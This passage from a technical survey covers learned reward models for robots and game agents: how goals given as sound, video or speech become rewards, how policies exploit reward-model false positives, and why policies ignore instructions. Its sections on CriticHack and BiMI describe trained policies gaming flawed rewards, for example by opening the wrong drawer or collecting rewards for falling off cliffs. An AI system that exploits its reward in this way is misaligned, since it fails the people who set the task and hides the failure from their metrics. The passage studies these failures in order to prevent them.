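Sound did better than text on five of the six items. Lenzen and colleagues suggest this is because game sounds match the action closely, while MineCLIP learned text from commentary that often had nothing to do with what was on screen. They also spent little effort choosing prompts, which may have hurt text and video more than sound. The large ratios for sand and dirt could therefore partly reflect weak text prompts.

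Sound failed when the agent had to place blocks instead of collecting them. Placing dirt sounds much like digging it, and placing a wooden plank sounds like placing anything else made of wood. No prior can fix this, because the recording doesn't contain the information needed to tell these tasks apart. Other errors come from the prior itself, which may output the embedding of the wrong activity. This is harder to catch than a wrong transcript, because a person can't read a vector of 512 numbers the way they can read "pick up the bowl".

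STEVE-Audio uses the mapped embedding to steer a policy. A program could instead compute a reward by comparing that embedding with the embedding of the agent's recent video, but Lenzen and colleagues did not test this. With this reward, an agent told to place dirt would probably be rewarded for digging it up.

### Turning the goal into states the agent can imagine

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) computes a reward from a goal given as a sentence or a short video. Its agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The model works with a compact description of each image, called a latent state. GenRL converts the goal into a sequence of latent states and rewards the agent for reaching similar ones.

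#### The gap between text and video embeddings

GenRL embeds the goal with InternVideo2, a vision-language model that takes either eight frames of video or a sentence. A network called the connector then turns the embedding into latent states of the world model. GenRL trains the connector without text. It embeds clips from the agent's own recordings, and the connector learns to predict the world model's states for the same frames.

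The connector therefore learns only from video embeddings, and a sentence about running doesn't have the same embedding as a video of running. Training like CLIP's only has to rank true pairs above mismatched ones, so all the sentences can lie in one region of the space and all the videos in another.

Mazzaglia and colleagues bridge this gap with a network called the aligner. During training, the program adds random noise to a video embedding e and trains the aligner f to recover the original:

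$$L_{\text{align}} = \big\| e - f(e + \text{noise}) \big\|^2$$

When a user later gives a sentence, the aligner treats its embedding as a noisy video embedding and moves it toward the video embeddings. This method also needs no text for training. But it assumes that the sentence's embedding is close enough to those of the right videos. If videos of another activity are nearer, the aligner may move the sentence's embedding toward them instead.

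Without the aligner, GenRL's average score fell from 0.76 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 an expert. Adding the aligner to a method that compares text with video by cosine similarity raised the score only from 0.67 to 0.68. The gap between text and video embeddings matters little in a comparison, because the right video can still score highest, but it matters far more when a sentence embedding becomes the input to a network that has only learned from videos.

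#### Reward in imagined practice

Once the connector has produced the target states, the agent practises inside the world model. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the reward is

$$r_t = \cos\big(g(s^{\text{imagined}}_{t+1}),\; g(s^{\text{target}}_{t+1})\big)$$

where g is the first layer of the network that turns latent states back into images. No camera image or simulator is involved at this stage.

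The target covers only eight frames, so it may start at a later stage of the movement than the agent does. If a simulated figure is lying on the ground and the goal is to run, for example, the target may begin with the figure already running. Comparing the two frame by frame would penalise the agent for getting up. The program slides the target along the imagined sequence to find where it fits best. It compares each state before that point with the first target state, and from that point on it compares the states with the target states in order.

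The table gives scores for some of the tasks with written goals, on the same scale from random to expert. All three methods use InternVideo2. The two similarity methods reward the agent for the cosine similarity between its video and the sentence.

| Task | Similarity, no world model (TD3) | Similarity, with world model | GenRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walk | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
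| Stick figure, run | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Open a microwave | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Turn on a burner | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Average of 14 tasks | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement over TD3 comes with the world model, and GenRL's way of computing the reward adds another 0.10 on average. It did worse on the burner. Mazzaglia and colleagues explain that the target states often include slight motion even when the goal is to hold still.

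The method needs no labelled goals, but it does need between 1.8 and 3.6 million recorded observations of each test environment. Some came from free exploration and some from agents learning the same tasks by reinforcement learning, presumably with the true reward. In the simulated kitchen, the agent could reach for one cabinet but couldn't open it, and it had probably never opened that cabinet in the recordings.

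The wording of the goal also matters. Mazzaglia and colleagues tuned their prompts, using "spider running fast" for the four-legged robot and "praying" for a kneeling pose. InternVideo2 did not reliably distinguish forward flips from backward ones. But GenRL, unlike STEVE-Audio's prior, can turn its target states into pictures, so a person can catch a misinterpretation before training starts.

Mazzaglia and colleagues did not test speech or signing. GenRL accepts video, but a video of someone signing "run" would probably fail because InternVideo2 would embed it as a person moving their hands, making the target a robot waving its arms. A signed goal would need its own encoder, trained to embed the sign for running near videos of running.

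### Policies that take the new modality directly

Another option is to skip the conversion and train the policy itself on several kinds of goal. *MUTEX* (Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu, 2023) does this by imitation, using human demonstrations of 100 simulated tasks and 50 real ones. Each task is described in six forms, including video. During training, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of one description using the others. The embeddings of the other five forms are then pulled toward the embedding of the video. Unlike GenRL, MUTEX needs matched examples to align the modalities.

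The table compares MUTEX with policies that each learned from one form alone, giving success rates in per cent.

| Form of the goal | Simulation, one form | Simulation, MUTEX | Real robot, one form | Real robot, MUTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, goal only | 41.7 | 50.1 | 52 | 64 |
| Text, step by step | 39.9 | 53.0 | 48 | 58 |
| Goal image | 58.7 | 61.6 | 42 | 62 |
| Video | 62.0 | 63.2 | 52 | 64 |
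| Speech, goal only | 22.3 | 40.9 | 32 | 50 |
| Speech, step by step | 28.4 | 46.0 | 46 | 60 |

In simulation, speech gained most from training alongside the other forms, and video gained least. On the real robot, failures from carrying out the wrong task fell from 35.4% to 16.7% of trials. A misread sign would cause the same kind of failure. But the speech was clean and synthetic. Adding signing would also require signed descriptions of the training tasks and another round of training.

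MUTEX also has no reward model. The robot therefore has no false reward to exploit, but it has no score it could use to practise a new command or check whether it has finished.

*VLAS* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language-action model to take speech directly, and compares this with transcribing the speech first. In the test, CALVIN, a simulated robot has to carry out five commands in a row. A policy completed 3.80 of them on average when given the correct text, and 3.13 when given transcripts of synthetic speech from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The VLAS model completed 3.70 with synthetic speech and 3.61 with recordings of ten real people.

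Transcription errors also build up over successive commands. With transcripts, the policy's success rate fell from 95.5% to 88.7% on the first command, a relative loss of about 7%, and from 58.2% to 40.2% on all five, a relative loss of 31%. Losing 7% at each of five steps would produce almost exactly this result, since 0.929⁵ is about 0.69.

Zhao and colleagues attribute VLAS's advantage over Whisper to its training on about 194,000 synthetic recordings of robot commands. VLAS isn't a better speech recogniser in general, since the model it builds on made slightly more errors than Whisper on a standard test of read speech. Whisper had no training on robot commands in this comparison, so fine-tuning it on the same recordings might close much of the gap.

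VLAS also argues that a transcript loses information such as who is speaking, which a robot needs for a command like "pick up my cup". The system identifies the speaker by voice and looks up what belongs to them. It averaged 86.5% on such personal tasks, compared with 19.2% for the text-based policy. But the text-based policy reached 82.0% with the same lookup, and VLAS fell to 16.0% without it. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from knowing who the speaker was, and a system that transcribes speech can keep that information by attaching the speaker's name to the text.

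## When the learned reward is wrong and the agent exploits it

Even if a system transcribes a command perfectly, the robot can learn the wrong thing because the reward model also makes mistakes. It can reward behaviour that doesn't fulfil the goal (a false positive, like the hallway reward in the maze) or fail to reward behaviour that does (a false negative). Both errors lower the reward model's accuracy by the same amount, but they affect training very differently.

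Suppose a robot has to fetch the red cup. In 100 attempts, it brings the red cup twice, the blue cup once and nothing 97 times. A reward model that gives a reward of 1 for either cup is correct on 99 of these attempts. If the policy is then trained to imitate the rewarded attempts and reproduces them in the same proportions, it brings the red cup two thirds of the time and the blue cup one third of the time. The same reward model is now correct on only 67% of attempts. The average reward has risen from 0.03 to 1, so the training curve doesn't show these errors.

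A second reward model never rewards bringing the blue cup, but it fails to reward one of the two attempts that bring the red cup. It is also right 99 times out of 100. Training on the single attempt it rewards still produces a policy that always brings the red cup, although the robot needs twice as many attempts to collect the same number of examples. False negatives do lasting harm mainly when the model misses every success, or consistently misses the better way of succeeding.

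Accuracy on a fixed test set overstates how reliable a learned reward is. Training shifts the agent toward attempts that the reward model scores too highly, so these attempts become more common than they were in the test set.

### False positives in game-playing agents

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Their agents played games that gave a true reward only at the final goal, and received learned rewards for following written instructions along the way.

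In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the learned reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and takes T steps, the current state is worth γᵀ. Suppose the reward model wrongly credits the agent with fetching a key, so the goal seems 20 steps away. The agent still has to go back for the key, so the goal is really 60 steps away. With γ at 0.99, the state's estimated value is 0.82, but its true value is 0.55. Huang and colleagues prove that underestimates leave an upper limit on the agent's shortfall unchanged, while overestimates can raise it. A higher limit doesn't have to mean worse performance, so the argument also needs experiments.

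Many false positives have been traced to the use of cosine similarity between the embeddings of the agent's behaviour and the instruction. In one problem, called state entanglement, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" get similar embeddings because they share most of their words, although they lead to different states. In another, called composition insensitivity, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine scores well just for picking up the tool. An agent told to switch off a machine and then service it may also score as well for doing the steps in reverse.

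To test for these errors, Huang and colleagues took pairs of matching videos and instructions and altered them so they no longer matched. They played videos backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps or removed one. The reward models still gave many of the mismatched pairs high scores.

They then trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, the grid world Minigrid and the survival game Crafter. One learned reward was a version of Pixl2R, the successor to LEARN, that scores the current frame. The other, ELLM-, compares the instruction with changes in the agent's trajectory. In all three, agents with either learned reward scored lower than agents with no extra reward, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was tiny. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards across much of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

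Another experiment compared missed rewards with false ones. One version of a perfect reward left out some percentage of the correct rewards, and another added a false reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives did more damage. However, a map has many more locations than correct rewards, so the second version probably contained many more errors, and the result supports the argument less strongly than the equal percentages suggest. Huang and colleagues also note that true rewards are very rare in their tasks, which may exaggerate the harm of false positives.

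#### The BiMI reward

Their remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), pays once for each instruction, and only when the score is high:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}}(\tau, l) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

Here τ is the agent's recent behaviour, l is the instruction and p(l | τ) is the reward model's score. The term in square brackets is 1 when the score reaches the threshold q̂. The deduction p(l) is the share of steps at which the score reached the threshold under the previous version of the policy. If that share was 30% for "climb the ladder", the reward for reaching the threshold is 0.7. If it was 2%, the reward is 0.98.

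Huang and colleagues set the threshold q̂ using examples of instructions that an agent had fulfilled, so that at least a chosen share of those examples would pass. This limits false negatives but gives no similar guarantee about false positives, because the examples include no failures.

The table gives the scores with Pixl2R. DEIR is a reward for observing something new, and it takes no account of the instructions.

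| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI improved Pixl2R by an average of 67% and ELLM- by 22%, but it made both worse in Crafter, perhaps because its deduction applies to any frequent reward, including one the agent has earned. The full combination was clearly better than DEIR alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. The two were about equal in Minigrid, and in Crafter the agent did better with DEIR alone, without any language reward. BiMI therefore undid much of the harm from a noisy reward model, but that model was clearly worth using in only one of the three games.

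### More successes and more wrong drawers

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy can exploit even the newer reward models trained on robot videos. They trained simulated robots with rewards from frozen copies of Robometer and RoboReward, while the simulator recorded what the robots actually did.

The robot's main task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure when the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, after 5,040 practice attempts per training run.

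| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training on Robometer appears to have worked if we look only at the success rate. The last two rows show no clear change in wrong-object failures, given margins of error of three to five points.

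Robometer's accuracy gave no warning either. On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Against a wrong-object failure, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because only 72 of the 424 failures were of this kind:

$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.85$$

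#### Why the wrong drawer spreads

The explanation applies to any training that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

The new probability of each attempt τ is its old probability π₀(τ) multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r(τ), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the probabilities change more.

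The next table shows what this formula predicts for the drawer task if every attempt of one kind earns the average score for that kind. With β at 0.5, the predicted changes are about as large as those Luo and colleagues measured.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Factor | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% | 25% |
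| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% | 48% |

Opening the wrong drawer earns slightly less reward than success, but training still reinforces it because it earns far more than the overall average of 0.32. To become more common, it only has to score higher than the attempts it can replace, and in most of those the robot achieves little.

If the wrong attempts also get the highest scores, strong optimisation eventually replaces successful attempts with these wrong ones. Luo and colleagues observed this in a simpler version of the drawer task, where the success rate fell.

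The trained policies also ran on a real robot, with 120 trials for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Both kinds of training raised the success rate.

#### A check before training

Researchers can use the rule before training because it requires only the starting policy's attempts. They run the policy once, label each outcome, score every attempt, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. They made seven of the nine predictions before training, and all nine were correct.

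In the most striking case, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another, nearly identical cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replaced correct ones. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, training on the same reward eliminated wrong stacks.

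The check takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, which is little work compared with a training run. But someone has to know in advance which kind of failure to look for.

Luo and colleagues fix this problem by changing the images that the reward model scores. After each attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position and renders the images again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, it now appears to have achieved nothing. This change removed the increase in wrong-object failures on both tasks, and on the real robot the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

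The repair needs no labels, but it does require a simulator in which a program can reset individual objects. The repair would also hide some side effects. If the robot knocked over a bowl that the instruction doesn't mention, the program would stand the bowl up again before the reward model scored the attempt. A simpler fix, withholding the reward whenever another object moved, did not work because the robot also nudged the other drawers when it succeeded.

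### Scores that follow the course of an attempt

The drawer and stacking tasks test one kind of mistake. For their survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues built a broader test, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators recorded when each part of a task was completed and when the robot undid it. The test includes four contrasts:

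- Motion without its effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper.
- A broken constraint, such as putting the right object in the wrong place.
- An achievement that the robot later loses.
- A missing view, where the camera doesn't show the evidence needed to judge the attempt.

The survey compares 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that chooses among fixed answers. The best final scores are good enough for filtering attempts, but scores given during an attempt are much less reliable. Liang and colleagues checked each second in which the true state of the task changed to see whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction.

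The table compares these abilities for some of the evaluators. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are specialised models, and the two general models received the frames of the whole video in order. Kendall's τ again measures final ranking. The correlation with time covers only successful attempts.

| Evaluator | Final ranking | Correlation with time | Real setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
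|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.47 | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| Elapsed time alone | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | – |

The last row is a control that ignores the video, so a high correlation with time again doesn't show that a model can judge the task. RoboReward is the clearest example among the learned models. Its scores rise with time in successful videos, but it detects only 4% of setbacks, partly because its five grades are too coarse to reflect most changes.

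GPT-6.1 Sol ranks final results best but misses three quarters of the setbacks. When it compares two frames at a time, it detects 36% of them, but only a third of the setbacks it reports are real. On videos where the robot lost progress or didn't finish, nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the true state of the task.

The evaluators failed most often on broken constraints. The general models were much better at detecting a dropped object than one in the wrong place. Robometer was among the best at detecting wrong placements but still missed at least half. An evaluator can recognize a drop as a setback without checking the instruction, but a neat placement in the wrong spot looks like progress unless it does check. The policies trained on Robometer exploited the same weakness when they opened the wrong drawer.

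Evaluators detected lost achievements somewhat more easily. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks the whole shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the correct score drops to zero. Of the nine evaluators whose scores are shown for this video, five lowered their scores, but two gave higher final scores than they had before the shelf fell.

These tests used recorded videos and trained no policies. A good final ranking is enough to select attempts for a dataset, but an agent rewarded at every step has much more opportunity to exploit the errors, because it can repeat motions that raise the score and ignore setbacks that don't lower it.

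#### Careless and unsafe attempts

An attempt can also complete a task but do it badly. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human evaluators on videos of real robots. The models were ReWiND, Dopamine (a specialised model) and GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to score the video. The models matched human judgements of which of two attempts was better 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but 52–62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would give 50%.

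One robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave it high rewards. In another video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

These examples are better evidence of over-rewarding than the agreement rates are, because a model can also disagree with people by rewarding good behaviour too little. Tian and colleagues compared attempts by adding up the scores from every frame, so an attempt that goes wrong near the end keeps the reward from its earlier frames. This may account for some of the disagreement. They did not train policies on these rewards, so their results show errors that a policy could exploit but not whether it would learn to do so.

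### Raising the threshold

A simple defence is to reward an attempt only when the reward model is very confident that it succeeded. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot policy that practises in videos, which a world model generates from the policy's actions. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each attempt succeeded, and the policy learns from the video only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

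Guo and colleagues report that the threshold substantially reduced false positives. Their robot's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, but that gain reflects the whole method, including practice on real attempts. They had to fine-tune the vision-language model first because it wasn't accurate enough. Fine-tuning required success labels from 250 real attempts, 50 in each of five kinds of task.

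A strict threshold also discards real successes. This matters little when a world model generates 500 attempts per task, but a physical robot has to spend time on new attempts to replace them.

It works only if successes are more common among the highest scores. For Robometer on the drawer task, they were less common. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from a study with a different starting policy, one that had already trained on learned rewards:

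| Attempts kept | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 256 | 100 | 156 | 39% |
| Top 64 | 23 | 41 | 36% |
| Top 16 | 3 | 13 | 19% |

Raising the threshold here would make the training data worse. A threshold removes low-scoring false positives but not the highest-scoring ones. A weaker training signal wouldn't solve this either, since Luo and colleagues found that it only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures.

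### Learning from failures

If the model scores a particular failure too highly, it needs examples of that failure. Tian and colleagues put examples in GVL's prompt, which requires no retraining. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding images from real failures raised GVL's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Agreement rose by about 10% on pouring and tool use, but there GVL also needed a score for each moment of a failed attempt.

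This method still needs recordings of real failures. Tian and colleagues got the moment-by-moment scores by running GVL ten times on each pair of attempts and keeping scores that agreed with a person's choice between the two. The examples and descriptions were also specific to each task, so a new task would need new ones.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate success classifier on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task and multiplied its score by Robometer's. 288 of the attempts came from policies in earlier experiments, including some policies trained on learned rewards, so the data included examples of what such training produces. Robometer alone raised the success rate from 23.0% to 31.4%, but it also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 6.6 points. The combined reward raised the success rate to 38.5% and wrong-drawer openings by only 2.1 points, which is too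 small to distinguish from zero.

The simulator generated these labels automatically, but in a real workshop a person would have to watch all 384 videos to label them. The classifier also covers only one task. For stacking, Luo and colleagues trained one version on 456 labels and another on 2,536.

They updated the classifier before the final training runs and then froze it, so a policy could still learn to exploit new errors. AGILE avoids this by updating its reward model throughout training, but it needs a filter to keep the agent's successes out of the negative examples. Updating a large vision-language model this way also takes a lot of computation, and Huang and colleagues considered it impractical for many real applications.

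World models need examples of failure too. When Guo and colleagues trained theirs only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that failed. After they added the policy's own attempts to the training data, it made that mistake only once, but it predicted failure for four of 30 successful interactions, up from two. No reward model could catch the false successes by watching the generated video, because the video shows the task being completed.

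### When the camera misses the evidence

Sometimes an evaluator should give no judgement. A camera behind the robot's arm may not show whether a switch has flipped, so any score would be a guess. None of the evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K had a way to report that the view was insufficient. When the video showed nothing about the task, most of the models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

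Hiding part of the evidence made nearly all of the models less accurate. Robometer's combined score for detecting progress and setbacks fell from 0.58 to 0.53, and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 0.47 to 0.34. A perfect score is 1.

With a single camera, a strict evaluator that abstains when the evidence is unclear would leave many attempts without a reward, because more than a third of the individual views in the benchmark gave partial or insufficient evidence. Each abstention would also need a reward value. If that value is zero, a robot that succeeds out of view gets a false negative. If it is higher than the reward for a visible failure, a robot can gain by blocking the camera.

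More cameras reduce the need to abstain, provided the reward model can combine their views. With extra cameras, the 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 improved from 0.48 to 0.57 on the same measure. Flora-Rewarder, which received all the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

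## Whether the agent acts on the instruction or guesses from the scene

In the drawer experiments, robots learned to open the wrong drawer because the reward model rewarded them for it. But even if the reward is always correct, a robot can learn to ignore its instructions when each training scene comes with only one task, because it can work out from the image alone what will earn the reward.

### Two rooms and two commands

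Suppose a robot trains in a grey room and a white room, each with a cup on the left and a bowl on the right. In the grey room the command is always "fetch the cup", and in the white room it is always "fetch the bowl". The robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing the named object and 0 otherwise.

At least three policies earn the full reward. The table shows what each would earn if a tester swapped the two commands, the positions of the two objects, or both.

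| Policy | Training pairs | Commands exchanged | Objects exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the named object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go left in the grey room, right in the white room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go left for "cup", right for "bowl" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that goes by the room fails when the commands are swapped. Its reward of 0 is correct, so tests of the reward model, such as reward heat maps and goal retrieval accuracy, would not detect the problem. The policy that has memorised a place for each word still succeeds when the commands are swapped and fails only when the objects move. Swapping the commands and moving the objects at the same time would let the room-based policy succeed again, because it goes left in the grey room, where the bowl now is.

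The obvious remedy is to train with both commands in both rooms. A policy that guesses from the room then earns only 0.5 on average, so training favours one that uses the command. A learned reward helps because it can score "fetch the bowl" in the grey room without anyone demonstrating it. But the reward model needs examples from the same room in which the command doesn't match the object fetched, or it too may learn to judge "cup" by the colour of the walls.

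### How much the scene gives away

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this problem with what they call scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, it is

$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K}\log_2 K_s$$

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. The two rooms have an entropy of 0 bits with one command each and 1 bit with two.

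In the four commonly used suites of LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the entropy of the task given the scene is only 0.880 bits. LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, contributes (10/40) × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. The remaining 0.05 bits is what a single pair of tasks with a shared scene would add, so in the other three suites the scene almost always determines the task.

*APT* (2026) derives what this means for a policy that learns by imitation. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H stand for uncertainty. Then

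$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the demonstrator's action. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction, which is at most ε. So if the image nearly determines the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction has almost the lowest possible training loss.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested trained policies with the instruction removed. These are the success rates in per cent for two of them:

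| Policy and input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5, without | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

On LIBERO-Goal, both fall to about 10%, which a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing, so its 98.4% score there is no evidence that it uses the instruction.

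### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the command while keeping the scene the same. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. Each LIBERO-Object scene contains six objects that the robot can pick up. If the usual command was to put the ketchup in the basket, the new one might be to put the milk there instead. The milk was visible, within reach and the target of another training task.

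Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the robot clearly went for and whether it completed the task with that object. The table gives the results as percentages, including those from six real scenes.

| Setting and policy | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed with requested object | Completed with original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
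| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

The policies still responded to language to some extent. When random nouns replaced the object names in LIBERO-Object commands, π0.5 completed the original task 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% with the original commands. When a random sentence replaced the whole command, the rate fell to 64.9%. In these scenes, π0.5 seems to need something that resembles a normal command, but which object the command names hardly matters.

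All four policies learned these tasks by imitating demonstrations, not from a reward, so this experiment is direct evidence only about imitation, though the two-room argument applies to both kinds of training. Later training on a success reward may not stop a policy from guessing from the scene, because guessing still earns the reward when each scene has only one task. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that such training raised its score on unfamiliar variants of the simulated tasks by only 0.4 points, although that score doesn't isolate instruction following.

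### What a linear probe can establish

The policies might have gone for the wrong object because fine-tuning had erased the name of the right one. Jiang and colleagues checked this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations x and gives each candidate object c a score:

$$\text{score}_c = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

The probe's answer is the object with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights w and b, and the policy stays frozen. Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations over the instruction's words and trained a separate probe for each layer of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. On held-out examples, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning.

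The policy's activations still encode the name of the requested object while the arm reaches for another one. The name is therefore not completely erased, but this is a weak result because the probe's input includes the activations for the name itself. It doesn't show that the policy has located the object in the image, or that the name affects the arm.

A probe can also track something other than what it was trained to estimate. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate how much of a task π0.5 had left to do. Its estimates explained 95% of the variation in the correct answers. But when they kept the images the same and changed the command from moving a pear to moving an apple, the estimate hardly changed. If this probe were used as a reward, the robot would earn credit for moving the pear when told to move the apple.

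Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a new probe with added examples that had changed commands and were labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the command but explained only 33% of the variation in progress under the original commands. They also edited the activations to raise the original probe's estimate of progress. Although progress could be read from the activations, this edit did not shift the policy's actions toward those from later in the task.

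#### Blocking the route from words to actions

Finding out whether a policy uses some information requires interfering with that information. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0.5, where the instruction affects the actions by two routes. One goes through the image features, which combine the words with what the camera shows. The other goes directly from the words to the part of the network that generates actions.

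The researchers swapped the requested object with another one and ran 200 episodes. The robot closed its gripper on the moved object in 29 of them, not counting cases where the object now stood in another task's usual target position. This count fell to 0 when they blocked the image route and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. The policy therefore does use its ability to find the named object, but the direct route often sends the arm to the object's old position instead. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict.

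This is the third policy in the two-room table, which goes to the place it remembers for each word. Zhang and colleagues also changed the request without moving any objects, using pairs of objects that had stood in different places during training. OpenVLA-OFT went to the location for the scene's usual task in all 100 episodes. π0.5 went there in only 36 of 200 episodes, and in 157 it went to where the newly requested object had stood during training. It reached the object itself twice.

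This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly went for the original object. Every LIBERO-Object target stands in one of only two places during training, which may explain part of the difference. A robot that goes to the milk's old place may find the ketchup there, and a test that records only which object the robot goes for will count this as sticking to the ketchup. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the two studies also used different sets of object pairs.

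Zhang and colleagues used their finding to correct π0.5 without retraining. At each step of generating an action, their method strengthens the effect of the image route and removes that of the direct route. The success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, and fell from 96.7% to 95.2% on the original LIBERO tasks.

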